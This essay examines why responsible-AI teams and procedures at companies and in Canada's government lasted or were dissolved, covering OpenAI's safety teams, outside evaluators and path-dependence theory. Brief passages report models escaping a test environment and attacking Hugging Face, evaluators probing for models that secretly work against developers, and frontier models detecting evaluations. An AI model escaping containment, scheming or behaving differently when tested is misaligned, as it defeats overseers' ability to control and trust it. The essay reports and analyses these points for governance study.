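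There is no sign that Microsoft took the four risk levels in its frontier framework from the four impact levels Canada had in 2019. When Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, it said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Rules that get stricter as the danger increases are common in risky industries, so Canada and Anthropic could easily have arrived at them separately.

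### Paperwork or changes to systems

Complaints that impact assessments become paperwork predate their use for AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on environmental, health and regulatory assessments, found that officials often do the minimum and tend to start late, when there is little room to consider alternatives.

Canada's completed forms give some support to the complaint. The employment department had to explain how it would confine a model that sorts employment insurance recalculations to its stated purpose. Its answer, in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, began by promising "strict adherence" to the Treasury Board's guidelines. The department was citing the rules that required the assessment as evidence of what it would do. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee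 reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might go wrong.

Some forms have been more useful. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that the immigration department had published an unusually revealing gender and diversity analysis with its assessment of a work permit tool. Lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can ask whether the tool treated a client unfairly. The assessment did not change the tool, but it gave outsiders information they could use to challenge it, which was one purpose of the 2018 proposal.

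Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that assessments had improved over five years, especially when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with technical staff. He was judging his own programme, but the longer questionnaire is consistent with his account.

The privacy office of San José, California, worked with Data & Society on an assessment that would let community groups influence a street surveillance pilot. Companies were using images of the city's streets to train software to detect potholes, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, work on the assessment was already under way when news of the pilot caused an outcry. By then residents had raised concerns, but the companies already had the images.

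The clearest example of an effect comes from Google DeepMind. According to Weidinger and colleagues, internal reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed that existing tests for discrimination were inadequate. Researchers then developed new ones, including tests of whether a model would guess facts such as someone's education from a photograph. The reviewers worked in the laboratory during development, and researchers were available to act on their findings. A Canadian department that buys finished software from a vendor may have neither advantage.

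None of this is a documented case in which an impact assessment made a government abandon or redesign a system. Such cases may exist without a public record, because officials who drop a bad idea at the design stage have nothing to publish. Canada could find out with little extra work, because its departments already complete the questionnaire twice. The rules require them to publish only the second version. If they published both, anyone could compare the planned system with the one the department launched.

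## Comparison with safety teams created after 2022

Canadian officials complete impact assessments because a government directive requires them to. No such requirement protected the fairness and ethics teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft. The companies may have closed these teams because their attention had moved from bias to catastrophic risk, or because central groups that could advise on a launch but not block it were easy to close.

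The catastrophic risk teams that companies set up after 2022 can help test these explanations. If the fairness teams closed because attention shifted to catastrophic risk, the newer teams should have lasted longer. If the fairness teams closed because they lacked authority, the newer teams should have ended in much the same way. Most of the newer teams known to have ended were at OpenAI.

### Superalignment

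OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team was meant to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI had not told its researchers how it would count the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests.

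In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. Several said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Quartz, the company told Wired that other research groups would absorb the work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. Their reply is the closest OpenAI came to publicly explaining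 the closure.

Superalignment counts as absorbed, but much of its expertise probably left OpenAI. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight safety researchers who had left, including cofounder John Schulman. Fortune (2024) reported that October that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the strongest evidence that attention does not protect a team. It could not get the chips it needed, even though its subject was as fashionable as any in AI and OpenAI had publicly promised it a computing budget.

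### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. His earlier team had started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led work on its first system cards.

Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that he had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other staff went to various teams. Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

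Altman had announced OpenAI's mission alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The company called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam left in July.

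Brundage's account makes Mission Alignment look more like the successor to AGI Readiness, since it took over some of that team's projects. Gizmodo thought it seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, but Mission Alignment's seven members promoted a mission and could not have replaced Superalignment's 25 researchers, who worked on controlling superintelligence.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams resemble Microsoft's Ethics and Society team more than Superalignment does. Each was a small central group whose work depended on other people listening to it. In each case, the company kept most of the staff but disbanded the group.

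### The 2026 merger and the Preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to WIRED, Chen also told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles.

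Meta and Microsoft had used nearly the same argument to justify moving responsible AI staff into product groups. Critics of OpenAI's merger replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so she knew the work she was taking over. But she is now also responsible for research that the safety teams may need to slow down.

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the hardest case to classify. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release, and OpenAI moved him to another job the next year, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding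 it.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate senior researchers now cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team, moved to work on self-improving AI. The tests therefore continue, but it isn't clear whether anyone below Jain is responsible for comparing risks across these areas.

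In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. The model was presumably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the next month. The company's Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary (Nolan, 2026), contains a rule for halting development. The slowdown suggests that a written threshold can still affect a model after a company has split up the team that used to test for it. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the old team's work may have made it possible.

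OpenAI was also changing in ways that had little to do with safety. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had closed its video app Sora and had lost twelve executives that year by Business Insider's count. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, and so did its chief revenue officer. In *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), a source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. A company that reorganises this often will break up some safety teams even if it has no objection to their work.

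### Teams that lasted

Looking only at teams that closed would make any kind of team seem fragile. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to lead research on much the same problems he had studied at OpenAI. Anthropic still had alignment researchers in 2026, and their work featured heavily in its September system card. The company also had a risk-assessment team that October, according to Akinai (2026), a Japanese newspaper editor.

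Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team studies how to keep very capable AI under human control. In August 2024 it reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by a further 37 percent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years. The team grew out of safety research that DeepMind began well before 2022, so it is only partly comparable to OpenAI's newer teams. Google has been less protective of other staff who work on catastrophic risk, as it showed in 2026 when it moved the responsibility unit to global affairs.

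There is no sign that researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind can stop a launch by themselves, so lacking that power can't be enough to end a team. Support from company leaders may matter more. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, so its alignment researchers probably depend less on one influential ally than Superalignment did on Sutskever.

### METR at Anthropic

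A company cannot reorganise an outside evaluator's staff, but it can end the evaluator's access. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text.

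METR had also begun to review Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a report section on models that automate AI research. The second version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside reviewers could at least get a company to revise what it told the public.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were receiving access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it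 would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

METR published an assessment on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

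Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers could see METR's estimate and that much of the evidence for it was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR had reported far less trouble with redactions in the spring. The increase may be partly because evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret.

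A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it had too few staff, some of them had close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The last objection is the strongest, since Anthropic could end the arrangement much as Google ended its ethics council. But METR has its own money and staff and could tell the public what had happened, so Anthropic could not end the arrangement quietly.

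### Dismissals and outside assessors at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

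The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI has not published the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if Korbak broke a rule about confidential information while doing what he thought his job required. In that case, OpenAI would have required its staff to work with evaluators without making clear what they could share.

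OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR agreed to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

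OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to delay publication and to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. It cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the evaluators can't find it in the records they are allowed to use, they cannot report it. They can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits their conclusions. The engineer might also hesitate to tell them after the October dismissals.

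In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements give evaluators only the resources each assessment needs. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, that such work might "not amount to much" if findings had little influence on development decisions. None of the four is known to have the power to stop a launch.

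### Attention, authority and executive support

OpenAI's teams for catastrophic risk lasted a shorter time than the older teams at Meta and Google. Superalignment existed for about ten months and Mission Alignment for about sixteen. Meta's Responsible Innovation team lasted roughly four years, and Google's lasted more than five. The shift of attention to frontier model risk may explain where companies hired people and what those people studied, but it did not protect the OpenAI teams.

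Lack of authority fits OpenAI's record better. The Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams could not block a release. The Preparedness team, whose tests were closest to launch decisions, lasted more than two and a half years before OpenAI divided its work. But researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have continued without a known veto over releases, as has Microsoft's FATE group. A central team without authority seems to survive as long as senior executives want it or have no reason to close it.

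OpenAI's teams are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the same executives decided what happened to them. Four closures at four different companies would be much stronger evidence. Weak revenue can't explain all the endings. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team while its revenue was falling, but OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work while its annual revenue was running above $40 billion.

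Meta's and Google's older teams also had several years to establish themselves before ChatGPT, while OpenAI's newer teams existed only during a race to release models. The newer teams may have lasted less time because of the speed of that race more than because of their subject or powers.

A better test would compare what happened to a fairness team and a catastrophic-risk team in the same company over the same years. Google is the closest case, because the unit it moved to global affairs in 2026 worked on both weapons risks and the psychological effects of chatbots.

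## How far path dependence explains the pattern

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The two groups worked on similar problems under the same financial pressure, so neither factor easily explains why only one survived. One difference is that product teams across Microsoft had built the office's reviews into their own work. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. It explains the survival of procedures and documents fairly well, but it explains the closure of teams much less well.

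### Increasing returns

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, objected that people often used "path dependence" to mean only that history matters. He preferred a narrower meaning, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely because switching becomes harder.

He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds, and after a second red it is three quarters. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red, another red ball raises the red share only to about 60.4 percent, so luck hardly matters by then, although it mattered a great deal in the first few draws.

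Pierson took four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur. One is the initial investment in setting something up, which gives people a reason to keep using it. Microsoft had to write a rulebook for AI products, and *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's new internal tool for the documentation that the rulebook requires. Another source is learning. Microsoft reports that 99 percent of employees have completed its latest conduct training, which prominently covers responsible AI. Replacing the rulebook would make some of that knowledge useless.

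Arthur's third source of path dependence is coordination, where something becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A model card is more useful when customers know to look for one. But developers name the sections of their cards so differently that they seem to have coordinated on little more than the idea of having one.

The fourth source is expectations, because people try to pick the option they think will win. For example, according to its change log for February 2026, Microsoft revised its frontier framework after lawmakers in Europe, California and New York had settled their rules, although New York's law was not due to take effect until 2027.

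The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a bad path matters only if someone could have known of a better one at the time, and that investors will usually find the better one because they can profit from it. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a political institution and collect the gains. He added that competition is weaker in politics than in markets, politicians have shorter time horizons, and the people who make political rules deliberately make them hard to change.

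His reply suggests that path dependence should be weaker inside a company than in government. A Canadian department can't repeal the federal directive on automated decisions, but a Microsoft vice president could close a team in a video call. The theory should therefore explain laws best, company-wide procedures less well and small teams worst, which roughly matches what happened.

A small team can still make itself hard to remove by building things that other employees use. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Some teams had built fairness measures into the platform where engineers compared versions of a product, so the results appeared automatically. Others had quickly built tools for a single product in response to an election or a critical news story. If a company closes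 a team of this second kind, it loses the members' knowledge but very little that other employees use.

### Four kinds of gradual change

An institution can last for years and still change a great deal. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four ways this happens.

In *displacement*, new rules replace old ones, as when Axon replaced its ethics board with a council that advises on a limited number of products. In *layering*, people add new rules to those already in force. In 2023, Microsoft wrote requirements for generative AI based on its older Responsible AI Standard. Over the next two years, it added its frontier framework and guidance on subjects such as chatbots that remember their users.

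*Drift* occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. Meta's Oversight Board can still overrule the company on a post, but Meta now also builds AI models, and the board has no such power over them. *Conversion* occurs when people use an existing rule for a new purpose. Developers turned the model card from a form about unequal performance into a report mainly about dangerous capabilities.

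Mahoney and Thelen expect how an institution changes to depend on whether its defenders can block change and how much freedom people have in applying its rules. If the defenders can block change, opponents add to strict rules and let loose ones go out of date. If they can't, opponents replace strict rules and reinterpret loose ones.

The model card fits Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, since nobody could stop developers from changing it and the 2019 proposal had invited them to adapt the headings. The scheme does not explain why most members of Axon's board resigned. They had no veto and Axon had plenty of freedom in deciding how to consult them, so the scheme implies that the company would keep the board and give it easier work. But the scheme is about rules, and it does not account for board members' ability to leave and explain why.

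The scheme also has no category for institutions that were simply abolished. Twitter fired its machine learning ethics team and Google cancelled its outside council, and neither company created anything similar to replace them.

### Structures kept for appearances

Some institutions last because they make an organisation look respectable. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and many businesses gain trust and money by adopting the structures society expects, even if these do not improve the work. In their account, managers then "decouple" the structure from daily activity and avoid inspecting the results too closely, as when hospitals count the patients they treat but try to ignore how many they cure.

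Microsoft and Google have published how many projects they reviewed but not how many they refused. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being asked to help with a major product three months before launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

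This evidence doesn't prove that the reviews have no effect. A company may keep refusals secret to protect its customers, and an auditor who had one recommendation rejected may have had ten others accepted. Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling was necessarily fraudulent. They expected committed employees to make things work informally, as many ethics specialists have tried to do.

### What the rival explanations predict

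A fair test of path dependence has to start from features the institutions had before anyone knew which would survive, and it has to consider other explanations. In hindsight, it is too easy to confirm path dependence by saying that every institution that survived had increasing returns and every one that didn't lacked them.

| Explanation | Institutions that should last | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
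| Path dependence | Those that many people have learned to use or have built on | A company easily drops a widely used procedure |
| Cost-cutting | Cheap ones, and most of those in growing companies | Closures in good years |
| Usefulness for the new task | Those whose methods help with catastrophic risk | A company closes a team that is studying its newest models |
| Legal mandate | Those that a law or government directive requires | Voluntary institutions last just as long |
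| Political pressure | Those that the people in power support or ignore | An institution survives a hostile change of government or owner |

Some of these predictions overlap. A document costs almost nothing to keep and is easy to copy, so its survival would support both path dependence and cost-cutting as explanations.

### Sixteen cases

The next table compares sixteen institutions that began before 2022. "Partial" release authority means that reviewers could affect some launches or that someone else made the final decision. The sponsor column shows whether the institution depended on one executive's support.

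| Institution | Began | Legal mandate | Release authority | One sponsor | Copyable document | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's FATE research group | Mid-2010s | No | No | Unclear | No | Continued |
| DeepMind's health review panel | 2016 | No | No | Unclear | No | Dissolved, 2018 |
| Google's executive review council | By 2018 | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear; lost its role over new models |
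| Google's Responsible Innovation team | 2018 | No | Partial | Unclear | No | Mostly absorbed, January 2024 |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | 2018 | No | No | Unclear | No | Absorbed, September 2022 |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | 2018 | No | No | Yes | No | Absorbed by a new council, 2022 |
| Google's outside council | 2019 | No | No | Unclear | No | Dissolved, April 2019 |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | No | Partial | No | Partly, as a rulebook | Repurposed; kept its older work |
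| Meta's Oversight Board | 2019 | No | Over posts only | No | No | Continued |
| Model cards | 2019 | Later, in part | No | No | Yes | Repurposed |
| Canada's impact assessments | 2019 | Yes | Partial | No | Yes | Continued |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | By 2020 | No | No | Unclear | No | Absorbed, March 2023 |
| Google's responsible AI research group | 2021 | No | No | Unclear | No | Absorbed, April 2024 |
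| Joint Deployment Safety Board | 2021 | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear; probably lost its role |
| Twitter's machine learning ethics team | By 2021 | No | No | Unclear | No | Dissolved, November 2022 |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | By 2021 | No | No | Unclear | No | Absorbed, November 2023 |

Sixteen cases are too few for statistics, especially when the person classifying them already knows how each one ended. Several classifications are also debatable. For example, Axon's new council took over only some of the old board's work, so another reader might call the board dissolved. The cases can support comparisons, but a percentage calculated from them would look more precise than it is.

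Nine of the institutions ended, and eight of those had no release authority. Among the six with at least some authority, only Google's Responsible Innovation team is known to have ended, and most product teams did not have to consult it.

Google's executive council and the board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI had the clearest power over frontier models, but other bodies now make the decisions about them. This weakens the apparently strong case for giving reviewers power over launches. Such authority may protect an institution from budget cuts but not from a company reorganising how it builds models.

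The two plain documents, the model card and Canada's questionnaire, both survived. Any organisation can adopt a form without hiring the people who invented it, so the model card remained in use after Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru stopped working at Google.

The sponsor column is the least informative, because outsiders cannot fill it in for eight of the nine institutions that ended. Interviews help a little. People at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their teams had gained staff and money because particular leaders backed them. One said such teams' work "can be wiped out overnight".

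### A test of timing

Five of the nine endings came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot have been reactions to it. These were the endings of DeepMind's health panel, Google's outside council, Axon's board, Meta's Responsible Innovation team and Twitter's ethics team. A sixth institution, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, had shrunk to about seven people by then.

The pace of closures did not clearly increase after ChatGPT's release. Fourteen of the sixteen institutions were active at the end of 2021. Three of them closed in the eleven months before the release, and four in the seventeen months after it. No others are known to have closed between April 2024 and December 2026, though two have unclear fates and may have closed in that period.

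The release of ChatGPT is an imperfect dividing line, because Microsoft's rush to sell OpenAI's newest models had already led it to shrink the Ethics and Society team. No similar evidence has emerged for the five earlier endings. For the later ones, their timing shows only that ChatGPT could have played a part.

### How the rivals compare

Cost-cutting fits the closure of Meta's Responsible Innovation team and Twitter's ethics team. It also fits a case that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, in which a company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer. But it does not fit what happened to Axon's board or to Meta's Responsible AI team, most of whose members moved into a growing group.

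Usefulness for work on frontier model risk better explains what happened to the institutions that survived than which ones survived. Microsoft's reviews and the model card were useful for frontier models, and companies adapted them. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team although it was useful too, since its last members were studying products built on OpenAI's models. FATE and Canada's assessments have lasted without becoming catastrophic-risk institutions.

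A legal mandate can't explain why most of these institutions survived, because only Canada's assessments had one from the start. Microsoft ran its review office for years before any law on frontier models applied to it. But the law has affected the work of the office's successors in frontier review, because Microsoft now uses the scope of the European, Californian and New York laws to decide which new models need its early tests for dangerous capabilities.

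Political pressure clearly mattered to Google's outside council, which ended after employees protested against one of its members. It can also change a government institution quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the mandate of Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, shifted twice in 15 months, towards national security. In the United States, though, the impact assessments for federal AI survived a change of president.

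Path dependence explains what happened to the institutions that became part of other people's routines. What happened to small teams depended more on the decisions of a few executives, whose reasons differed by company.

### Whether the inheritance helped

The main reason to reuse old institutions is that it saves time. Stix (2021) observed in *Foundations for the Future* that governments often turn to existing institutions when something unexpected happens, because building new ones takes longer. Companies can do the same. Microsoft already had a review process when it began selling access to other developers' large models. By 2024 it was applying that process to every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service and to every release of Phi, its own family of smaller models.

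Microsoft's pre-2022 responsible AI office did not put it ahead on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which had no comparable office, published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Microsoft published its own in February 2025. Microsoft had less reason to hurry because it relied mostly on OpenAI for its most capable models. But the comparison suggests that old procedures saved more time on ordinary reviews than on deciding which capabilities would be too dangerous to release.

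The argument against what companies inherited from earlier responsible AI work is that it included voluntary disclosure and self-assessment as well as useful procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management standards. The median score was 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explanation, and most had not documented a dedicated risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function for AI safety.

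*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Its main objection is that some safeguards need a trusted outsider to verify them, and companies that only regulate themselves don't have one.

It is less certain that the weakness was inherited. Model cards and internal impact assessments got companies used to judging their own products. But Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote their own safety policies and judged their own compliance, without a large responsible AI office to copy from. Companies may prefer to check themselves even without a precedent.

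Governments provide better evidence of harm from inherited institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. Four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Their prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses the system.

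Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found. Old mandates are probably only part of the reason. A country without a frontier developer has little power over how companies elsewhere train their models, so even a new agency there would find it easier to regulate the local businesses that use those models.

Later institutions may inherit today's frontier frameworks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes them among the "foundational imprints" of AI, early choices that leave lasting traces in later systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the internet, where early technical decisions persisted even after their risks became apparent. Regulators who want outsiders to check companies' safety claims will probably find it easier to require this now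 than after ten more years of self-assessment.

### Design lessons and their objections

A legal duty is the most direct way to protect safety work, because a company that closes the team doing it must still assign the work to someone else. But companies may then do only what the law requires. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could win changes by presenting a problem as one of compliance or product quality. Problems that fitted neither description rarely got priority, a result the researchers called "minimum viable ethics". A law about weapons and cyberattacks could likewise leave bias a low priority. Lawmakers could write a broader duty to assess any serious harm, but a vague rule would leave companies free to reinterpret it, a freedom Mahoney and Thelen associate with conversion.

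Reviewers also need a fixed place in the release process. Required reviews gave ethics teams more bargaining power, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. Some companies began with optional reviews, for which staff had to keep "banging on virtual doors", and made them compulsory once product teams were used to them. Yet the scientist whose findings would not matter worked at a company with this kind of process. A compulsory review may only produce better records of problems the company chose to ignore, unless reviewers can block a launch or take a dispute to someone who can. The requirement also has to cover trials with real users. Otherwise a company can start a trial before the review, as Microsoft did in India.

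Protected funding would help a team that depends on one powerful supporter. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a public promise of computing power but no way to enforce it. Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded by an irrevocable trust, has survived open disagreements with the company. But an institution with guaranteed funding has less reason to keep up with the technology, and its owner can point to it as proof of good behaviour while making the important decisions elsewhere. Funding also doesn't guarantee access, so Axon's board members could have had a generous trust fund and still learned of the drone announcement too late.

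Companies still assess their own systems, as they did in the earlier period, and outside verification would address this. The California report recommends that policymakers use the industry's expertise but have others independently verify its safety claims. Even a law requiring companies to admit outside evaluators might not be enough, because models can behave differently during tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that frontier models can detect an evaluation with up to 80 percent accuracy.

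The most serious objection to all of these protections is that a durable institution can preserve the wrong task. A permanent, well-funded office with a legal duty to test face recognition would have been little use against a model that helps people write malware. Stix points out that building a new institution may take less time and political goodwill than changing an old one. This is a good reason to protect a kind of work, such as independent testing before release, more firmly than any particular office or list of dangers.

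Regular reviews of an institution's task would help it adapt. Microsoft has promised to discuss improvements to its frontier framework at least once a year. But a company can also use a review to drop an inconvenient commitment, as some developers seem to have done. It could reduce that risk by publishing its reasons before it drops a task and naming the unit that will take it over. If an office moves its staff from bias audits to weapons tests, for example, outsiders should be able to find out who now does the bias audits.
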